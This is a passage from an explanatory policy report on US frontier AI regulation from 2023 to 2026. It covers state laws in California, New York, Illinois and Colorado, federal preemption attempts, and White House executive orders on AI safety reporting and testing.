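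A respectable argument against them was that a careful developer could not be sure in advance that it had complied, because there was no agreed test for when the risk of helping someone build a weapon became "unreasonable". The bill offered courts some guidance, such as comparing a company's protocol with those of its competitors, but much would have depended on lawsuits. Newsom may have had this objection in mind, and it would have justified his veto better than the message he wrote.

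General deregulatory sentiment does not explain Newsom's veto well, because he had just signed more than a dozen other AI bills. A narrower presumption against regulating risks without empirical proof fits better. Newsom contrasted the bills he signed, which dealt with "specific, known risks", with the vetoed bill, which dealt with catastrophes that had not happened. Demanding empirical proof before regulating such catastrophes has much the same effect as a general dislike of rules, since the proof may arrive only with the disaster.

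Lobbying is harder to assess. CalChamber and Newsom both worried about innovation, and the duties that were dropped were the ones that would have cost companies most. Successful lobbying could have produced this result, but so could a sincere compromise, and the votes and bill texts don't show which did.

Party conflict was not the main reason SB 1047 failed and SB 53 became law, since a Democratic governor vetoed the first bill after Democrats had written and passed it. The Senate's final vote hardly changed, from 30 to 9 for SB 1047 to 29 to 8 for SB 53, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. In the Assembly, support rose from 48 votes for SB 1047 to 59 for the weaker SB 53. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* lists Irwin and two Republicans, Dixon and Sanchez, among the 59, and all three had opposed SB 1047. The lighter bill evidently met some legislators' objections, but the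 governor's change of position mattered far more.

Advocates changed their position too. Economic Security California Action, which co-sponsored SB 1047, said in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that the veto forfeited the country's most promising opportunity for guardrails. It then became one of the three organisations behind SB 53, according to the California Legislature's analysis, *Artificial intelligence models*.

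### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted its law. The sponsor, Alex Bores, later became the first target of the fund Leading the Future. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

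Governor Kathy Hochul, another Democrat, signed that version on 19 December 2025, eight days after President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. She signed only after legislators had agreed to amend it. In her memorandum, she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. Legislators passed the amendments in 2026, and Hochul signed them on 27 March.

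The amendments replaced much of the bill's text with California's but kept several of New York's own provisions, according to MultiState. The original bill defined a large developer by its spending on computing power. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* says a $500 million revenue test was to replace this definition, in line with SB 53. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes the result as narrower and less punitive than the bill that passed in June. Companies must file disclosures, report safety incidents and publish documents on how they manage risk, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*.

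Copying California's SB 53 only partly addressed Hochul's complaint about vague obligations, because that law is specific about deadlines and documents but does little to define how safe a model has to be. New York reduced the vagueness mainly by requiring less.

The final Act gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. In this respect it is stronger than SB 53, under which California's Office of Emergency Services mainly receives reports and can make rules only to recognise equivalent federal standards. New York's regulator could therefore make its state's law more demanding without another vote in the legislature. Whether it does will depend on its staff and on what the governor wants.

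### Illinois and the return of audits

Illinois followed California's text even more closely but restored one of the duties California had dropped. The Senate passed SB 315 by 52 to 5 in May 2026 and the House by 110 to 0, according to AnIntent's *Illinois SB 315 Frontier AI Audits*, which credits NBC News for the figures. Governor JB Pritzker, also a Democrat, signed it on 6 July.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and its list of subjects for a safety plan. It shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and raises the maximum fine for repeat violations to $3 million. Large developers must also register with the state's emergency management agency and pay fees that cover the cost of running the system. These fees address the kind of resource shortage that had troubled Colorado's insurance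 commissioner.

The main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

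The Illinois audit is weaker than the one in California's SB 1047, despite the similar wording. SB 1047's auditors would have checked whether a company had met the duty of reasonable care and respected the ban on dangerous releases. In Illinois, auditors check whether the company has published what the law requires and followed its own plan, so a company with undemanding standards can pass. SB 1047 would also have given the attorney general the full audit report on request, while Illinois guarantees officials only a redacted version.

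Even this limited check has some value, because outsiders can compare companies' plans but have no good way to find out whether employees follow them. The auditor must describe any material departure from the plan and assess whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority.

The unanimous House vote for SB 315 is surprising because Republicans resisted Colorado's insurance law, which also regulates private companies. One likely reason for their support is that SB 315 burdens a handful of very large firms, mostly based outside the state. Newsom counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in California. Insurers and small employers, by contrast, have offices and customers in every legislator's district.

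The companies had also changed their position. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported SB 315, while trade groups warned about liability and the effect on open-source work, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*. Developers already had to follow most of the same rules in California, so the extra cost was modest. Republicans could vote for the bill without opposing the industry's best-known firms.

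### Weaker laws that spread

By December 2026 only California's law was fully in force.

| Law | Signed | Takes effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, California | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; safety plans and audits from 1 January 2028 |

No company can have broken the New York or Illinois laws yet. In California, only the attorney general can seek a fine. The state must start publishing annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports in January 2027, and these should be the first official account of what has been disclosed under the law.

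Supporters of compromise can cite how quickly the rules spread. California took almost 23 months to go from the first draft of SB 1047 to a binding law, but two more states adopted similar rules within ten months of SB 53's signing. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market, Dougherty (2026) reports for Capitol News Illinois. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the states have created a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their most advanced models there as well as everywhere else. The light first law also led to stricter rules, with audits returning less than two years after the veto. The Illinois House voted unanimously for its law, which is hard to imagine it doing for SB 1047.

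The opposing view is that the companies got rid of the provisions that would have constrained them. Audits will begin two years later than SB 1047 required, and with a narrower purpose. Neither California nor Illinois has since enacted that bill's duty of care, release ban, shutdown requirement or checks on cloud customers. If a developer in either state discovers that its new model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, these laws require it to follow its own plan and describe the risk honestly. They give no official the power to stop the release on the grounds that the model is too dangerous.

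California's compromise, SB 53, also had mixed effects on other states. It gave Illinois a law to build on, but also gave Hochul a milder text to substitute for a bill that New York's legislature had already passed. Without SB 53, New York might have ended up with a stronger law, or Hochul might have vetoed the bill, as Newsom had vetoed an earlier one in California.

The case for the compromise is stronger for people who mainly want information about frontier models. A state learns more from a modest law in force than from a strict bill that its governor vetoes, and a new governor cannot revoke any of the three laws alone, as they could an executive order. The compromise offers much less to people who think some models should not be released at all. Newsom's veto was the decision that set them back most, and winning over more Republicans would not have prevented it.

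## Attempts to block state AI laws, 2025 and 2026

Even if a state law escapes a governor's veto, federal law can override it, which is called preemption. From May 2025, President Trump and Republican leaders in Congress tried to preempt state AI laws. They failed twice in Congress, and Trump then turned to measures that needed no vote.

### The moratorium and the 99–1 vote

In May 2025, House Republicans added a clause to the year's main budget bill that would have stopped states enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214. The Senate can pass this kind of budget bill by a simple majority, so the Republicans, with 53 of its 100 seats, needed no Democratic votes. But everything in such a bill must concern spending or revenue, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband grants. States that wanted the money would have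 to pause their AI laws.

The clause did not replace the state rules with federal ones, and many Republicans outside Washington objected. Seventeen Republican governors signed a letter against it. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, also opposed it, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect a state law that stops companies from imitating musicians' voices. On 29 June, she and Cruz agreed to shorten the pause to five years and to exempt laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness. But an exempted law still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and a company could have argued that almost any such law did. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day and joined the Democrat Maria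 Cantwell in proposing to delete the whole clause. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, against.

That margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz voted to delete the clause too, because nobody gained by defending it once the deal had collapsed. A better sign of the opposition's strength is that Republican leaders, who could lose only three of their own senators, evidently could not count on keeping the rest.

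In the autumn, supporters of preemption tried to attach it to the defence bill, which Congress treats as essential and passes every year. This route was harder because the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore support from some Democrats. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded in early December that the bill would go ahead without preemption.

### What a president can do alone

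On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it, he argued that state laws create 50 different regimes and push companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some regulate business outside the state's borders. He named only one law, Colorado's AI Act of 2024.

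The order could not cancel that law or any other. Federal law overrides state law, but for this purpose it includes only the Constitution, treaties, statutes passed by Congress, and regulations that agencies issue under powers Congress has given them. Trump's order binds only his own officials, so a developer that ignored California's SB 53 could not use the order as a defence in court. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the order with airline deregulation and the Clean Air Act, where Congress chose to displace state rules.

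Trump therefore had to work through the powers that federal agencies already had.

| Measure | Who acts | What it can do in law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Litigation Task Force | Justice Department | Ask a court to strike down a state law that breaches the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law |
| List of "onerous" state laws | Commerce Department | Nothing directly; it picks targets for lawsuits and funding cuts |
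| Condition on broadband grants | Commerce Department | Withhold money, if the statute that provides the money allows it |
| Federal disclosure standard for AI models | Federal Communications Commission | Override state rules, but only within the powers Congress has given the commission |
| Policy statement on deceptive AI | Federal Trade Commission | Announce how the agency reads an existing statute; courts may disagree |
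| Proposed legislation | White House | Nothing unless Congress passes it |

The last of these produced the White House's national policy framework of March 2026. It urged Congress to override state laws inconsistent with the administration's approach and to legislate on children's safety, intellectual property and free speech, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The framework is only a request unless Congress enacts it, but it would then be the most powerful item on the list, because a statute can displace state laws directly.

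In the order, Trump told the officials drafting this proposal to exempt state laws on child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI. He set no such limits on the task force's lawyers.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published its proposed statement on 1 July 2026 (Moriarty, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, 2026). The order's deadline had been in March. The commission enforces a federal statute against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the proposed statement, as Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) reads it, a company deceives its users if it steers a model's answers towards an aim that it has not disclosed and that users would not expect. The FTC argues that a state law requiring a company to do this would force it to break federal law. It says such a state law is "impliedly preempted", which means that it gives way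 to the federal statute even though Congress never mentioned AI.

The second step is the weak one. EPIC (2026) objected that the commission had not shown how a company deceives anyone by obeying a state law. If the offence is not disclosing an aim, a company might comply with both federal and state law by telling users which law it follows. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) objected that the commission would decide which AI outputs are accurate enough, violating the First Amendment's protection of speech.

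The statement would barely affect the frontier laws in any case, because they require plans and reports and do not regulate a model's answers. The order poses a more serious threat to them by directing the Commerce Department to list laws that compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. A developer could make the same argument against SB 53 in court.

### The lawsuits and the broadband money

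The Justice Department set up its task force on 9 January 2026. The task force first acted on 24 April, when the department asked to join a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against Colorado. According to LawFuel, this was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law.

In August the department supported xAI again, against a Minnesota ban on services that let users turn a real person's photograph into a nude image. The bill had passed the state Senate unanimously and the House with one vote against, according to CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit*. The department argued that the ban went further than federal law and covered lawful conduct, as The New Republic's *Trump’s DOJ and Elon Musk Think AI Has a Right* reported. A district judge refused to suspend the ban, but on 2 October an appeals court put it on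 hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The White House had said it would not target laws that protect consumers and children, and Minnesota describes the ban as a response to sexual images of children made with products like xAI's.

xAI started both cases and the department joined them later. Neither has produced a ruling that a state AI law is invalid. The task force may also no longer have a single purpose. In October the attorney general folded the department's "prior AI Task Force", apparently this one, into a new body that coordinates prosecutions and civil cases involving AI, according to MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*.

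The threat to withhold money has had more visible effects, although the government has been slow to define its terms. Congress gave the states $42.45 billion to extend broadband, but they will need only about half of it for construction. The order denies states with "onerous" AI laws their share of the rest, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The Commerce Department missed its 11 March 2026 deadline for explaining the condition, then promised guidance within two months, and later by the end of the summer. *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Neenan, 2026) reports that in September the department directed some of the money to homes that still lacked service and said that more guidance was not coming right away.

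Some state legislators have already backed away from AI bills in response to federal pressure. In Missouri, some Republicans balked at a colleague's bill that would have always held a person or company liable for harm done by an AI model, because they feared losing $900 million. Louisiana lawmakers dropped or stopped work on four bills after the Republican governor's office told them the White House objected. Both examples come from Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI BIll Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026).

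An official at the agency running the programme said it had only "a handful of states" in mind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Roth* (2026). House Democrats told the agency that withholding the money on these grounds would be unlawful, and they may well be right, since Congress attached no condition about AI to the funds. But a legislator in Missouri could not know which laws the agency would choose or how a court would rule. The vague threat probably deterred more bills than a published list of five or six laws would have.

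Many states were not deterred. ABC News reported that more AI bills were introduced in state legislatures in 2026 than in 2025, some of them by Republicans. Illinois passed its frontier law while the attempts to block state laws were under way.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado is the one state that repealed a major AI law while the federal government was attacking it, so it is the best test of whether the pressure worked. Its 2024 Act covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, insurance, health care and education, and had little to do with frontier models. Companies that built or used these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". Companies that used them also had to run a risk management programme, complete an annual impact assessment, and tell people before a system helped to decide their case.

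Colorado politicians were trying to change the law long before Trump's order. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, invited the legislature to revise it when he signed it, according to LexBlog. Attempts to amend it stalled in the spring of 2025. Polis called a special session in August, but legislators failed to agree on a rewrite and only moved the starting date from February to June 2026, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, But The FTC Says That’s Not Enough*. He then convened a group of companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to negotiate a replacement.

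On 9 April 2026, during those negotiations, xAI sued, arguing that the Act forced developers to build the state's preferred opinions into their products. The Justice Department added a claim under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, arguing that a company that must avoid unequal outcomes between racial groups will have to treat individuals differently because of race. On 27 April the court suspended enforcement at both sides' request, with a replacement for the Act already on the way, and no judge assessed either argument.

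The replacement passed the House by 57 to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1, and Polis signed it on 14 May. It drops the duty of care, the risk management programme, the annual assessments and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). Companies must still give notice. When an automated decision goes against someone, the company must explain it within 30 days, let the person correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, offer review by a human who can overrule the system.

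This may be nearly as useful as the old law to someone turned down for a loan. But it does much less about discrimination that no single applicant can see, which the assessments were meant to address. An accurate explanation of one refusal does not show an applicant that the system refuses one group twice as often as another.

Federal pressure probably hastened this outcome but is unlikely to have caused it. The governor had wanted a lighter law for two years and supported the ten-year moratorium in Congress, which his attorney general, Phil Weiser, opposed. His office praised the new law for keeping Colorado "a top state for innovation and entrepreneurship", according to MLex's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs legislation amending state's AI law* (2026). Democrats controlled the governorship and both legislative chambers throughout. Colorado is therefore a clearer example of deregulatory sentiment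 within the Democratic Party than of Republican power over a Democratic state.

The litigation has nevertheless continued after the repeal of the law it challenged. The court's order also covers the replacement, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Colorado's attorney general has agreed not to pursue any violation that occurs before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, or in the 14 days afterwards. The state adopted its detailed rules in late November 2026, and xAI then had 28 days to make that request, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the FTC's July statement still used the repealed Act as its main example.

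Colorado does badly on the tests set out at the start. Its first binding duty will take effect more than two and a half years after the first law was signed, and may not be enforceable even then.

### The case for one national rule

The case for preemption is stronger than the moratorium made it appear. An AI model is the same product in every state, and its developer cannot easily build 50 versions. State laws can also contradict one another or themselves. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an example from Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association: online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. Schruers also warned that small firms might withdraw from states where the rules were too hard to follow. A start-up with ten employees cannot spread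 the cost of a legal department over billions in revenue, as a large company can.

Economists have found that costs of this kind can be substantial. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) studies French firms, which take on many extra labour-law duties when they reach 50 employees. Firms just below that threshold innovated noticeably less than their size would predict. Their innovation also rose less when demand for their products grew, presumably because growth would take them over the threshold. The paper estimates that the rules reduced innovation in France by about 5 per cent. Almost all of the loss was in minor improvements, and more radical inventions were barely affected.

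A second study, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022), examined Google's app store before and after the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018. About a third of the apps disappeared, and the rate of new releases fell by half.

Both studies support the view that rules deter innovation. They give less support to preemption, because neither measures the cost of having many different rules. The European law replaced differing national laws with a single one and the apps still disappeared, so what rules require may matter more than how many governments write them. The French result also complicates the usual remedy of exempting small firms, since the exemption made firms reluctant to grow. Neither study compares the lost innovation with the harm that the rules prevented.

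The patchwork argument is strongest for laws like Colorado's, which reach any employer or lender that uses automated tools. The replacement for Colorado's law has no exemption for small businesses, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). The argument is much weaker for the frontier laws, which mainly bind a few very large companies and share much of their wording.

Competition with China is the argument Trump uses most. In the order, he described a race in which American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". None of the three state frontier laws lets a state delay the release of a frontier model, though such a delay might well slow the United States down. Notifying rejected loan applicants in Denver has no obvious bearing on competition between AI laboratories.

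### States as testing grounds

Defenders of state laws borrow an idea from Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a single state could try a policy without risk to the rest of the country. In December 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, called the states "laboratories of democracy", arguing that they can try different approaches and Congress can copy what works. Alan Butler of EPIC added that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them.

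The audits that Illinois added to California's rules are a modest example of state experimentation. Colorado is a less clear example because its 2024 Act never took effect. The legislature found out that companies strongly disliked the Act, but nobody learned whether annual assessments catch discrimination or what they cost. States also can't experiment safely with catastrophic risk, because a pandemic that began with an AI model in one state would spread to others. Fiefia accepts this and would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. His Utah bill would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. He withdrew it earlier in 2026 but plans to reintroduce it, and he says states have stepped in because Congress has not acted.

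So the disagreement is largely about what would replace the state laws. If Congress enacted serious duties for frontier developers, one national rule would be better than 50 state ones. The 2025 moratorium offered nothing in their place. In his order, Trump promises a "minimally burdensome" standard, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*, likewise hopes that the threat of a presidential veto will push Congress towards a light-touch law. Schruers himself said that preemption for its own sake was not the aim. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fiefia objects even to a pause of that length, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

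### A split inside one party

Preemption divided Republicans. Trump, Cruz and the House leadership wanted to override state AI laws. Blackburn, 17 governors and legislators such as Fiefia wanted states to keep their powers, some because they distrust large technology companies and others because they dislike federal control of any kind. Polis, a Democrat, sided with Trump on the moratorium.

This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the polarisation claim, in which polarised parties vote as blocs. If Republican senators had voted as a bloc, the moratorium would have become law in July 2025 without any Democratic votes, and California might never have enacted SB 53.

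The defence bill points to a second complication, which is that the Senate's 60-vote rule hinders new safety laws but also makes it hard for Congress to override state ones. Gridlock gave supporters of frontier AI laws a reason for pessimism in 2023, when no state had one, but it now gives some protection to the laws that three states have passed.

What Trump did after Congress refused supports the claim better, because he used an order that his successor can revoke. But revoking it would not automatically revive the bills that Missouri and Louisiana set aside.

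Party conflict also seems to have influenced the choice of target. Racial discrimination is an old party quarrel, as Jacobson and colleagues noted, and Trump's order named the one prominent state AI law built around it, Colorado's, but none of the frontier laws. The assistant attorney general who announced the Colorado intervention spoke of "woke DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion), according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). A law may be safer from federal attack if it avoids subjects on which the parties are already hostile to each other. But the Justice Department opposed Minnesota's ban even though almost every Republican in the legislature supported it.

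Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have won full control of six more state governments (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A statute that simply removes state AI laws now has little chance of passing. The lawsuits and the funding threat do not need a vote in Congress, so they are likely to remain the main federal danger to state laws while Trump is president.

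## White House policy reversals on frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

Presidents made federal policy on frontier models without Congress, which was arguing about state laws. In October 2023, Joe Biden ordered developers to report on their most powerful models, and Donald Trump cancelled the order on the first day of his second term. For more than a year Trump promised the industry freedom from restrictions, but in June 2026 his administration barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company switched them off for everyone.

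### Biden's reporting duties

Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives presidents some control over industry for national defence. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models powerful enough to endanger national security. Until the department set its own definition, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold California later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

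Companies had to describe their current and planned training runs, state who held each model's weights, and explain how they protected the runs and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to get a model to do something dangerous. Until the government issued guidance on these tests, companies had to include the results of any they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

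All of this only produced information. The reporting section gave officials no power to stop a release, and a company that had never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons had, at first, no results to report. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025) reports that the exchanges were confidential and that the public knew little about how they worked in practice. It is therefore hard to tell whether the reports ever changed a decision.

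Even a president acting alone did not move especially quickly. In September 2024, more than ten months after Biden signed the order, the Commerce Department followed a pilot survey of companies with a proposed regulation that would have made the reporting permanent (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*, 2024). The department had not finished the regulation when Biden left office.

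### The revocation

Trump revoked Biden's AI safety order within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. The proposed regulation and the duty to submit test results stopped that day, according to *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Biden's order had created a binding duty much faster than any of the state legislatures did, but the duty lasted less than 15 months.

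Trump's campaign platform gave two reasons for revoking Biden's order, which match the two explanations for weak AI policy. It said the order hindered innovation, which reflects deregulatory sentiment, and promoted "Radical Leftwing ideas", which reflects partisan hostility. The second complaint did not apply to the reporting duties, because disclosing a training run is not left-wing. It had more to do with other parts of the order, which told agencies to guard against discrimination by AI systems.

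Trump revoked one of Biden's AI orders but kept another, then a week old, that made it easier to build data centres. He told reporters that it sounded like something he would like. This is modest evidence that he cared about what a policy did as well as who had signed it, though he did not seem to know the order well. Some of his supporters in the industry were vague about the harm the revoked order had caused. Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the AI company Scale, complained of that order's length but declined to name a damaging provision.

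Agencies had already completed much of the work Biden's order required, and had published reports on AI's effects on areas such as cybersecurity, education and public benefits. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, said at the time that this work would stand whether or not Trump rescinded the order. The main loss was the continuing duty to report, which would have become more useful as models became more capable.

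### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The AI Safety Institute, a small testing body within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), survived the revocation under a different name. In February 2025 all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs, and Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) described the institute as gutted.

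In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that national security had served as a cover for "censorship and regulations". CAISI must now concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its mandate mentions covert, malicious behaviour only in the AI systems of foreign adversaries, although an American model could behave that way too. CAISI must also oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, an odd task for a body meant to test American products impartially.

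The testing agreements continued and then expanded. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

| Federal measure | When Trump took office | Mid-2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports on training runs, model security and large computing clusters | Compulsory | Ended |
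| Reports of red-team results | Compulsory | Ended |
| Permanent reporting regulation | Proposed | Halted |
| Government testing before release | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Testing body | AI Safety Institute | CAISI, with 20 to 30 full-time staff |

The agreements give the government more direct evidence of what a model can do than Biden's reports did. Companies often supply CAISI with versions that have weaker safeguards or none, so its staff can test them instead of relying on the company's account. But a developer can refuse to sign an agreement, whereas Biden's reporting requirements were compulsory for every company above the threshold.

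CAISI's weakness is its small staff, given that developers recently released six models within three months. The staff figure comes from the German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026). The White House also removed CAISI's director, Collin Burns, after realising that Burns had once worked for Anthropic, and Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned within three months, according to other outlets cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Bills to give CAISI a basis in statute would make its mandate harder to rewrite, but a president could still choose its director.

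### Mythos and the cancelled ceremony

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives. Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

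By May the White House had settled on a much milder plan, an executive order that would let developers volunteer their models for government review. It invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on Thursday 21 May. Officials called it off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, trace the decision largely to a call that morning from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly relayed fears within the industry that voluntary review would become a licensing system and slow American companies down. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*. Neither company responded to Axios's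 requests for comment, so the public does not know what the two men said.

Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. An unnamed source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation".

The disagreement was among Republicans and their business allies, and Democrats had no part in it. Bessent reportedly favoured signing. A few days earlier, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from his political movement had asked for compulsory testing. Partisan conflict therefore explains little about the cancellation. Deregulatory sentiment, lobbying and fear of China all explain it fairly well, but they are almost impossible to separate because Sacks combined all three, arguing on behalf of companies that stood to benefit.

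### The May draft and the June order

Trump signed the order on 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. In *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, Pompilio (2026) calls the text nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable changes from the draft. The government's maximum review window fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. The order also adds the commerce secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult, where the May draft had named only the head of NIST.

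| | Biden's order, 2023 | May 2026 draft | June 2026 order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers' duty | Compulsory reports | None; voluntary review | None; voluntary review |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for biological models | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capabilities | Same as the draft |
| What the government gets | Information and test results | Access to the model for up to 90 days | Access to the model for up to 30 days |
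| Compulsory licensing | Not part of the reporting duties | Expressly not authorised | Expressly not authorised |

When Sacks objected, the draft already stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised a compulsory licence, "preclearance" or permit. The drafters had addressed the industry's main fear, but Trump still postponed the order. He signed it after the 90-day window was cut by two-thirds, which fits his explanation that he was worried about delay. Ninety days is a long time in an industry that releases a new leading model every few weeks, so the objection to the draft was not frivolous.

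Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which is the order's official text, the review works as follows.

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified benchmark for what a model can do in a cyberattack. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies.
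3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners use the early access to strengthen their defences.

The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, and the public may wait longer.

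A threshold based on what a model can do can include a small model that is unusually good at hacking, which Biden's order and California's SB 53 could miss. But the developer has to bring the model to the government's attention, and outsiders cannot check the threshold because it is classified. The new order also covers only cyber capabilities, while the reports required under Biden's order had included biological weapons and self-replication.

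The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies further gaps in the order. Developers can decline to take part, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. The order provides no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically asked for any to run the clearinghouse meant to coordinate software repairs. CSIS questions why the Treasury should lead that work when most of the government's cybersecurity expertise is elsewhere. According to the German Marshall Fund, the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency has shrunk from 3,400 staff to 2,200.

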